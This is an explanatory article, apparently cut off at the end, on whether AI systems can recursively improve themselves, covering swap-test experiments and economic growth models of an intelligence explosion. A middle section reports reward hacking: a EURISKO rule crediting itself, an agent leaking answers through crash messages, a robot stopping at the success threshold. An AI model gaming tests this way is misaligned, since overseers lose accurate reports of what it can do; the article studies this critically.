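Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed to have produced a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four ran a swap test, in which the earlier and later improvers work on copies of the same system with equal budgets. In three of the four, the later improver did better. In one of these, by Tan and colleagues, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. In the fourth, which tested a system called STOP, the later improver did better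 when it ran on GPT-4 but not when it ran on the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

Recursive improvement in the strict sense has therefore happened, but only in small experiments on tasks that a computer can mark. A successful swap test covers only one step, so researchers would have to repeat it over many generations to show that the gains build on one another. Later gains could shrink if improvements get harder to find.

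### Four experiments

The best-known experiments in self-improvement have not passed this test. The oldest is EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in 1981. It worked by rules of thumb, and it could write new rules, revise old ones and apply this process to itself. Lenat entered it in a national championship for a game of space battles. EURISKO designed fleets, simulated fights and adjusted the designs after defeats. According to Huxiu, it won in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers changed the game's rules. The victories are good evidence that EURISKO could design fleets, but they provide little evidence about whether its later rules were better than its earlier ones at producing new rules.

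The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), from the company Sakana AI and university researchers, is a coding agent that rewrites its own harness. It is named partly after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that would change itself only after proving the change worthwhile. Such proofs are rarely practical, so the Darwin version tests each rewrite on coding tasks. It also keeps an archive of varied agents and can return to any of them, so several lines of development can continue at once, as *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes. Its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%.

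The experiment assumes that agents better at fixing software will also be better at rewriting themselves. That is plausible, but later work on such agents found that an agent's own score can be a poor predictor of how well its descendants do. The Darwin Gödel Machine beat a version with a fixed improver, but Chen and colleagues classify this as a comparison of two whole runs, so it does not pass the swap test.

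The third system, AIDE², comes closer because its makers tried to run the test. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a model, with a fixed budget in dollars. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the first one's code and results and rewrites the code. The rewritten agent replaces the old one if its solutions score higher on data that it could not see while working. In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system kept seven. The inner agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that engineers at Weco AI had developed over two years.

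The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the run, including one on weather forecasting. Its changes were ordinary, such as reading short summaries instead of its whole history and trying another approach when progress stalled.

But the engineers' agent did all the rewriting in the outer loop. The improved agents worked on the test tasks, and none of them helped to make its successor. The eight-day run was therefore repeated optimisation, although it optimised a research agent.

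Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran a swap test, which they call an *ignition test*. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps and had it rewrite a copy of its own code for another 50 steps. The engineers' agent started from the same copy and had the same number of steps. Over three runs each, the average final scores were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The discovered agent got near its final score in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the researchers called the result inconclusive because there were so few runs, so AIDE² has not passed the test. They wrote that more runs would cost too much.

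The fourth experiment changed a model's weights. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) had agents improve the later training of a 30-billion-parameter language model for a public contest on reasoning puzzles. In each round, eight agents started from the same setup, which people had checked. One ran it unchanged to measure how much results varied by chance, while the other seven each tried a different kind of change, such as a new mixture of data. Another agent then read the results and wrote instructions for the next round. The experiment lasted several weeks.

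| Round | Internal score | Contest score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the agents' model came eighth out of about 4,000 entries. In round 3, the agents raised the internal score sharply by training on equation puzzles, the model's weakest subject, but the contest score barely moved. Under the new instructions for round 4, the agents were to accept a lower internal score if the contest score might rise. Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. The change was sensible, but people had already written a permanent rule making the contest score the final measure.

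A-Evolve-Training did not pass the swap test either, because nobody compared the later instructions with the earlier ones on equal terms. Although every round began from the same setup, the instructions included the best settings found so far, so later rounds may have scored higher because of those settings rather than because the search had improved. Shi and colleagues ran the campaign only once and do not present it as proof that recursive self-improvement is close.

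### Why the score is the weak point

These systems all keep changes that raise a score, including changes that raise it for the wrong reason. In an early example, one of EURISKO's rules got close to the maximum rating for usefulness by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. Researchers now call this *reward hacking*.

Luck alone can also raise a score. Suppose that a system tries 99 changes, none of which makes any difference, and that each test result contains some random error. The second result has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the first, the third has a 1 in 3 chance of being the best so far, and so on. As Chen and colleagues show, the expected number of changes that the system keeps is

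1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

AIDE² kept seven of 99 changes, and two further runs kept four and two. On the same assumptions, a run in which every change was useless would still keep seven or more about one time in nine. The number of accepted changes is therefore weak evidence that AIDE² improved. The results on the four outside benchmarks are much better evidence, because the system did not use those benchmarks to choose its changes.

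A system that improves on its practice tasks often improves less on others. Chen and colleagues cite the Mendel Gödel Machine, a relative of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which went from 50.8% to 93.2% on its 60 practice tasks but gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two outside tests. Sometimes an agent cheats more directly. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent that had to build a program for a task it could not solve. It built one that crashed with error messages revealing the answers, then submitted those answers.

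Using another AI model as the judge may not help, because it can make the same errors as the model it judges. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model trained on the verdicts of its own judge. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that was correct stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers.

A further problem arises when a system can change its own evaluator, because a more lenient evaluator also produces higher scores. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) concludes that such a system needs an evaluator it cannot change. AIDE² did this partly, by hiding the data that decided which agents survived. During its main run, reward hacking on a separate set of programming tasks fell from 55% of cases to 32%, even though nobody had selected for that. This is encouraging, because it suggests that stronger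 optimisation need not produce more cheating when the deciding score is hard for agents to access. But one change in the final agent was an honest repair to a faulty scoring script, and an agent that can repair its test could presumably also rig it.

These systems also need a reliable score, which limits what they improve. Tan and colleagues surveyed 45 of them and found that 69% worked towards targets that a computer could check easily, such as passing a set of software tests. Much of AI research has no such target.

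### Five levels and an objection

According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, researchers in China proposed a five-level scale in September 2026 for how much of its own improvement an AI system can direct. At the lower levels, people lead the development. At higher levels, the system increasingly finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them, and at Level 5 it improves the process of improvement itself. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), which describes a system that learns skills for robots, uses what appears to be the same scale. It places the system at Levels 1 to 3 and does not claim Level 5.

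The scale helps describe what people still do, but a high level doesn't prove progress. A system could rewrite its own improvement method without any help and make it worse. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) instead has a scale for grading the evidence, and its highest level in effect requires a swap test.

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, doubts that experiments like A-Evolve-Training lead to full self-improvement. UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement* gives two reasons. Programs that improve through feedback have existed for decades, in evolutionary computation and in learning from rewards. It is also much harder to build an AI that does research by itself, develops its own training and hardware, and tests the results in the real world.

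The first reason is a fair one for not calling every optimiser recursive. The part about hardware is too strict for this concern, because a system could pass the swap test repeatedly by changing only software. It would then depend on people for chips, which may slow it down, but its gains would be just as recursive.

Bentley's demand for real-world tests is harder to dismiss. In a robotics experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, the system kept a change only if it passed repeated trials, including some on new scenes. Some changes passed, yet in 123 rounds the robot never completed the task it was meant to learn. The test counted a reach as successful once the arm came within a certain distance of the target, and the agent had learned to stop exactly at that distance. People also had to repair the harness about twice for every new skill the system kept.

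## What decides whether the gains speed up or fade?

Even if AI systems passed the swap test generation after generation, their gains could shrink as the easier improvements ran out. Economists have studied the same problem in human research for decades, and most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion start from one of their equations.

### Two brakes on research

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995. In the notation that AI researchers now use, it is

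dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β).

- **A** is the level of technology. For AI it usually means software efficiency, so when A doubles, the same result takes half the computing power.
- **dA/dt** is how fast A is rising.
- **L** is the number of researchers.
- **δ** is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- **λ** measures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.41 times as fast, because some of them repeat one another's work.
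- **β** measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same researchers raise A by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, their percentage gain has halved by the time A has quadrupled.

With a fixed number of researchers and any β above zero, percentage growth keeps falling. Jones argues that technology has kept improving anyway because it allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers.

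AI could supply researchers much faster. Suppose AI systems can do all the research and a company has a fixed amount of computing power, C. Software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, so L = C · A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β).

Everything in front of the A is now constant. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β), so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas, and growth speeds up. If λ is smaller, growth fades, and if the two are equal, it stays steady.

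*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Chan and colleagues use it for λ/β, the returns to research effort, and r has that meaning below. Both quantities cross 1 where λ equals β, but elsewhere they can differ considerably. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.2, for example, λ/β is 2 and the exponent is 1.2.

Gains can also speed up at very different rates for the same r. With λ at 0.4 and β at 0.2, r is 2 and each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 15%. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, r is still 2, but each doubling raises the growth rate by 41%.

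### A laboratory that speeds up and one that fades

Suppose two laboratories have fully automated their research, and software in both is improving at 69% a year, compounded continuously. If that rate never changed, the level of the software, A, would double every 12 months.

In the accelerating laboratory, λ is 1 and β is 0.5. The first doubling takes about 10 months, because growth is already rising, and each later doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before: about 7 months, then 5, then 3.6. An endless series of these doublings would take only 2.9 years in total. At that point A becomes infinite, which mathematicians call a singularity.

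In the laboratory where gains fade, λ is 0.5 and β is 1. The first doubling takes about 14 months, and each later one takes 1.41 times as long as the one before, so the second takes about 20 months and the third about 29.

| Software efficiency, compared with the start | Accelerating laboratory | Steady growth | Fading laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.8 years | 1 year | 1.2 years |
| 4 times | 1.4 years | 2 years | 2.9 years |
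| 16 times | 2.2 years | 4 years | 8.7 years |
| 1,024 times | 2.8 years | 10 years | 89 years |

The three paths differ by only a few months at the first doubling, so they are hard to tell apart that early. Even in the laboratory where growth fades, software becomes 16 times as efficient in under nine years.

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects A to become infinite. Something the equation leaves out would slow the real process before then. The equation could still describe much of A's growth well, just as an exponential curve describes the growth of bacteria well until they run out of food.

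### Does accelerating growth have to turn vertical?

In the equation above, any exponent larger than 1 makes the curve go vertical. Ord shows that this result depends on the form of the equation and doesn't hold for all feedback. If dA/dt equals A · log A, for instance, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, but only as fast as log A. A eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite on every date. He thinks an equation like this could apply if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number grew.

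Some alarming data would not point to a singularity. Ord's example is a measure of AI that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year, but it would never become infinite.

He also objects that these equations treat improvement as continuous, whereas a real laboratory has to build one system before that system can help with the next. The time for one trip around the loop is the *generation time*. Suppose the first round takes 6 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before:

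6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months.

An unlimited number of rounds would fit into a year, so A would become infinite within that year even if each round added only a fixed amount.

If every round takes 6 months instead, the laboratory completes two rounds in a year and twenty in a decade. If the first round doubles A, the second multiplies it by four, the third by eight, and so on, A reaches 1,024 times its starting value after two years. However large these gains are, A stays finite at any given time, because the laboratory has completed only a finite number of rounds and each multiplied A by a finite amount.

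A vertical curve therefore requires the generation time to approach zero, and to do so quickly. Rounds of 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 months, where the *n*th round takes 6/*n* months, also shrink towards zero. Yet 100 of them take about 31 months and a million take about seven years, and the total has no upper limit, so A is still finite on every date. Ord proves that both of the following conditions are necessary, and that together they are enough:

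- the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time;
- A grows beyond every limit as the number of rounds increases.

Exceeding one condition cannot make up for failing the other. The time condition is very demanding. In the halving example, the tenth round would have to take about eight and a half hours and the twentieth about 30 seconds. A single training run for a frontier model can now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

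Ord thinks the generation time will more likely reach a minimum. Progress would speed up while generations were getting shorter, then continue at a much higher but steady rate, and eventually level off as AI approached a ceiling. That is hardly reassuring, because a steady pace ten times today's would still produce a decade of progress each year.

Published charts usually show doubling times, which can mislead. In the example with fixed six-month rounds and growing gains, the doubling time falls from 6 months to 3 and then to 2, although no round gets shorter. Ord suggests that governments could require frontier companies to report their generation times.

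### How large is r?

Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ and β separately. If software has been improving at a steady rate while the number of researchers grew, the two brakes must have cancelled out the effect of the extra people. This requires λ times the growth rate of research effort to equal β times the growth rate of A, so

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) ÷ (growth rate of research effort).

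Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three fields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field and compared it with existing estimates of how fast the field's software had improved. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% range of 1.07 to 3.21. The ranges for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) include values above and below 1.

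Chan and colleagues work out what these numbers would mean if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back:

1. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
2. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before.
3. The first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency.
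4. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, which Ho and Whitfill themselves call unrealistic. They hope that the ratio λ/β is more reliable than λ or β alone. If λ is 1 and the ratio is right, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

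The paper counts are also a poor measure of effort. Modern language models use "residual connections", shortcuts between the layers of a network, which owe much to computer vision research that a count of language papers leaves out. If the missing effort grew more slowly than the effort Ho and Whitfill counted, the true r is higher than they found. For output, they had only an average rate of improvement for each field, so they had to assume steady progress.

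Their other measure of effort uses OpenAI's staff and spending on computing from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew by about 0.85 a year and computing by 1.3, in continuously compounded rates. Weighting computing at two-thirds, roughly its share of research costs, gives growth in total effort of about 1.15 a year. Software efficiency grew by about 1.1, which puts r at about 0.96, this time just below the threshold of 1.

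The estimates could also be too high or too low for other reasons. The historical data come from years when companies were also buying far more computing power, and Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates may credit software with gains that depended on that computing power. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if experiments need more computing power, all their estimates could fall below 1. However, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, could not establish how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power.

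Tadepalli's model replaces the single r with two, one for efficiency and one for the range of tasks AI can take over. Both have to be above 1 for the gains to speed up, because an AI that took on new tasks without becoming more efficient would only spread the same computers over more work. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the range of tasks.

Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from their plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. That figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The draws are more useful for showing which measurement matters most. An explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so better data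 on it would help more than better data on all the other inputs combined.

Even a precise value of r would describe only the period in which it was measured. Ord points out that whether a curve turns vertical depends on its entire course, and that slow growth now could be followed by fast growth later, or the reverse. An r above 1 is therefore evidence for an explosion but not proof of one.

### Gains that get lost on the way

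The step L = C · A assumes that every gain in software efficiency produces an equal gain in research labour. In a real company some of the gain may disappear along the way. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore follow the loop one link at a time. Each link has an *elasticity*, which is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. With a fixed number of people and computers, AI progress keeps accelerating only if

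r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1.

Suppose r is 1.4, but a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by only 0.8%, and a 1% gain in capability raises research effort by only 0.8%. The product is 1.4 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.9, which is below 1, so progress fades even though r is well above 1. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loop is still too weak to sustain its own acceleration, though it has been getting stronger.

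Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the loop with a number like the one that epidemiologists use for a disease, where each case leads on average to more than one new case or fewer. His "recursive reproduction number" is

R = χ · a / σ.

- **a** is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research.
- **χ** is the share of that benefit that survives testing, review and training and reaches the next system.
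- **σ** is how much harder the same gain makes further progress.

Suppose a gain could raise later productivity by 10% while making further progress 5% harder. If 60% of the benefit survives, R is 0.6 × 10/5, or 1.2, and the effect of the gain grows from one cycle to the next. If only 40% survives, R is 0.8 and the effect fades. In the simple case of Jones's equation with AI labour, a is λ, σ is β and all of the benefit survives, so R equals r.

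A company could therefore cross the threshold without more intelligent models, by getting better at checking and using their work. This is another reason to doubt that progress takes off at human-level ability. In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more computers speeds up progress but does not change R. So rapid progress does not prove that AI is amplifying its own gains, and a company with an R slightly above 1 might notice nothing unusual at first.

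Burtsev's model also limits how fast gains can grow, which fits with Ord's result. With R at 1.2, a small gain can grow by at most 20% per cycle, however much research the company does. If a cycle takes six months, that is 44% a year, and growth can exceed that rate only if R rises or the cycle gets shorter. As researchers use up the possibilities of one approach to AI, σ rises and R eventually falls below 1 again, though a new kind of design could restart the process.

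Companies can also push one another over the threshold. Suppose each gain at either of two companies leads to 0.7 of a further gain at that company and 0.4 of a gain at the other, through published papers and staff who change jobs. Neither company would reach 1 alone, but together they reach 1.1. Someone watching each company separately could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry. Burtsev's numerical scenarios illustrate how such loops behave but do not estimate R for any real company.

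### Evolution, chips and the burden of proof

With so little direct data, both sides have looked for evidence outside AI research. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* examines how much intelligence a system gains when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. Like Turing, he uses an atomic pile as an illustration, but he specifically uses the first one, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942. The key number for the pile was k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produced.

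The physicists let k reach 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until they shut it down. It grew this slowly because it depended on a small share of neutrons that were released late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The reactor therefore shows that the speed of growth depends on generation time as well as on k, although Yudkowsky does not claim that minds behave like uranium.

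He describes three possible outcomes for AI:

- In a *fizzle*, each further gain in performance takes many times more computing power than the last, and the returns soon become negligible.
- In a *combustion*, AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and growth gradually speeds up.
- In an *explosion*, AI gets far more out of each improvement than it put in, and can reinvest it quickly.

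Yudkowsky argues for high returns. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better minds do not seem to have become drastically harder to produce. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent, so he expects it to improve much faster than human civilisation has.

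He admits that the evolutionary comparison is greatly simplified. The fossil record may suggest that β was low for evolution, but it cannot be used to estimate λ, because *Homo erectus* did not design *Homo sapiens* and so there was no feedback to measure. It is also unclear whether the difficulties of evolving brains by natural selection apply to engineers changing a neural network.

The philosopher David Thorstad examines the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become many times more intelligent than the average person. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that its leading defenders fall well short of supporting the growth it requires. Bostrom, for example, assumed that a system's "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to improve, might fall as the system became more powerful. Thorstad objects that over fifty years, huge gains in computer hardware have brought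 ever smaller gains in intelligence, so recalcitrance seems to have risen (online *Summary* of the paper).

Diminishing returns do not rule out an explosion. The accelerating laboratory had a β of 0.5, so its ideas kept getting harder to find, but its progress still sped up because its workforce grew faster than the difficulty. Economists have had the same argument about economic growth in general. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* reports the finding that research productivity is falling sharply. It also reports a reply by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who argue that growth can still accelerate if productivity falls slowly enough.

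This reply rebuts the claim that an explosion is impossible, but Thorstad makes the weaker claim that its defenders have not made their case. Estimates of r could provide the missing evidence, but so far their ranges are too wide. His hardware argument also has a weakness, because whether the gains in intelligence got smaller depends on the scale used to measure them. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Because Elo is logarithmic, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially.

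### More researchers or better ones?

Good argued about machines that become more intelligent, whereas most of these models describe machines that need less compute to run. In the step L = C · A, a rise in A gives the company more AI researchers but doesn't make them more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion".

Ord suggests that the models may give a lower limit, because AIs doing research to make AI cheaper could also choose to make it more intelligent whenever that would help more. This seems reasonable if those AIs are already as good at research as people. But it doesn't model how intelligence itself grows, and nobody knows how to convert intelligence into a number of researchers. Being twice as intelligent might be worth far more than having twice as many colleagues, which would raise r. Intelligence may also have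 grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r.

In some versions of the model, A does represent more capable AI. In one of them, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI software, from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow kind has to feed back into research. AI could therefore keep getting better at speeding up code while improving much less at work that has no clear score.

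On some measures, a curve could turn vertical without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If the system stops making mistakes on some set of tasks, that average becomes infinite, although the system's accuracy has only risen to 100%. The system may still be unable to learn a new subject or have an original idea.

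## What could hold the process back?

An r above 1 speeds up progress only if the extra AI researchers have everything else they need. They need computers for experiments and data for training models. Some tasks may still need people, and the main training run of a new model takes months. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could overcome all these limits, but they call the evidence mixed and in some cases indirect.

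### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose building a new AI system takes 100 days of work, done one task after another, and AI does 90 days' worth of it 100 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9 and the other 10 stay the same, so the project takes 10.9 days, about 9 times faster than before. If AI speeds up 99 days' worth of the work by the same factor, the project takes 0.99 + 1 = 1.99 days, about 50 times faster than before.

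| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI 1,000 times faster | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

With 90% of the work automated, an AI that is 1,000 times faster is hardly more useful than one that is 100 times faster. Automating 99% of the work helps far more. Once AI is fast, progress depends mostly on how soon it takes over the remaining tasks. A laboratory can reduce the delay these tasks cause by moving its staff to them, as in Tadepalli's model.

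The remaining tasks include some of the most important. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a 2026 paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found that no system disclosed by a company sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleague Rishi Bommasani are starting a nonprofit called STABL. Its paper *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Part of its evidence is that expert reviewers rejected research papers by AI agents.

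Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and others that covers both hardware and software. In this model, as in Tadepalli's, an intelligence explosion can happen even if some tasks stay difficult to automate, as long as automation advances quickly enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they would slow the rest.

### Researchers or computers?

A company with a million AI researchers and no more computers than before could not test a million ideas at once, but the researchers might learn more from each experiment by choosing and designing it better. Economists measure how far one input can stand in for another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. Here the inputs are researchers and computers, rather than the different research tasks in Tadepalli's σ.

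- If σ is 0, the two work only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers on a single shift. More drivers are no use without more taxis.
- If σ is between 0 and 1, extra researchers help, but only up to a ceiling.
- If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

A common formula for research effort, with equal weight on both inputs, is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

K is computing power and L is research labour, each as a multiple of today's level. The table shows how much research effort rises as researchers are added while K stays at 1. It ignores duplicated work.

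| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No ceiling |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a ρ of −0.2 (a σ of about 0.83) and finds that unlimited AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times. At that pace, a decade of progress would take four months, so even a ceiling on the speedup may not be much comfort. The formula is also a guess about untested conditions, since no laboratory has multiplied its researchers by a million while keeping the same computers.

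Whitfill and Wu worked out when progress would keep accelerating without limit if AI did the research and the number of computers stayed fixed. With σ above 1, λ has to be greater than β, which is the same as r being above 1. With σ exactly 1, λ is first multiplied by the weight on research labour, so if that weight is a third, λ has to be more than three times β. With σ below 1, ideas would have to get *easier* to find as software improved. In that case human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

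### What the companies bought

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how four AI companies reacted to changing prices. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. If computers can easily replace researchers, the companies should have bought a lot more computing per employee. A σ of 2 would mean that when salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, computing per employee rises by 2%.

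The data cover 27 company-years at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from a business database, salaries from financial statements and job advertisements, and the price of computing power from chip rental costs. They then fitted two models.

In the first model, research needs people and computing power, and the estimate of σ is 2.58, so computers and researchers are good substitutes. In the second, research needs people and experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, and the estimate is −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that research needs people and these experiments in fixed proportions.

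The models give different results because the first uses the price of a unit of computing and the second uses the price of a full-size experiment. Suppose the price of computing halves while the largest training runs come to use four times as much of it. A full-size experiment then costs twice as much. Companies were spending a growing share of their research money on computing. In the first model, this means they bought much more computing as it got cheaper, which suggests that it could replace staff. In the second, they spent more on experiments even though the price had risen, which suggests that they could not do without them.

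Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu report that their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but calculating computing prices a different way lowered the first estimate to 0.89, just below the threshold. The second estimate is less solid because they had no figures for research computing. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of full-size experiments constant by assumption. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot.

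### Do small experiments carry over to large models?

The choice between the two models depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. If they do, better software doesn't relieve the shortage. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company repeat last year's biggest experiment with half the computers. But the company's newest model benefits from the same gain, so a full-size experiment still takes as many computers as before.

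Researchers can get by with less compute by testing ideas on small models and extrapolating. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change whether an explosion happens. For extrapolation to change that, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at it.

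Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and might find better ways to do so. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of innovations that help more as models get larger. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post for Epoch AI, treats this dependence on scale as a crux of the debate. If the best ideas look unremarkable on small models, a laboratory full of AI researchers might test and discard them. Genewein and colleagues, however, attribute most efficiency gains to many small changes that add up, although these could depend on scale too.

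Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ, and a suitable one is easy to describe:

1. Assign teams at random to different combinations of research labour and computing power.
2. Ask every team to cut the cost of training a small model.
3. Compare the results to see how far extra labour made up for less computing.
4. Apply each improvement to a series of models, each ten times larger than the last, and record which ones still help.

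The third step estimates σ, and the fourth shows whether small experiments are enough. The differences in labour would have to be large. With ten times as many researchers, research effort would be 2.8 times as large if σ is 0.83 and 3.2 times as large if σ is 1, and these results would be hard to tell apart. With a thousand times as many, it would be 10 or 32 times as large. A company couldn't hire a thousand times as many people for a trial, but it could run a thousand copies of an AI agent. The result would then apply to that agent, whereas a better researcher might need fewer experiments.

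Companies could also publish more about how they do research. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting of how much computing goes to AI-directed experiments. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Those reports would at least replace the one-third guess with reported figures.

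Even a strict shortage of computers would not stop progress, because companies keep buying more. According to Genewein and colleagues, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year, and spending on computing has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade. Together, these nearly quadruple the amount of computing every year. Progress would then depend on how quickly companies build chip factories and data centres, which is much slower than improving software but has still been fairly fast.

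### Data

A lack of training data could be another constraint. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are.

The usual reply is that AI can produce its own data, as AlphaGo Zero did with its games and STaR with its correct reasoning. This has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding. Genewein and colleagues think AI systems might overcome a shortage of good data fairly smoothly by learning from simulations and the real world.

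The method works best where checking is quick and cheap. An agent that changes some training code can soon measure whether a small model trains faster, but a biologist may wait months to learn whether a treatment worked. AI research might therefore speed up while biology lags behind for lack of data. STABL calls for researchers to test this by studying whether gains in fields with plentiful data carry over to fields without it.

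Data may matter more than it does in the usual models of AI progress. Epoch AI suggests that most software progress might come from better data rather than better algorithms. That would strengthen the feedback loop if AI systems can write and select the data themselves, but weaken it if better data depends on human experts, whose numbers grow slowly.

### Waiting for the training run

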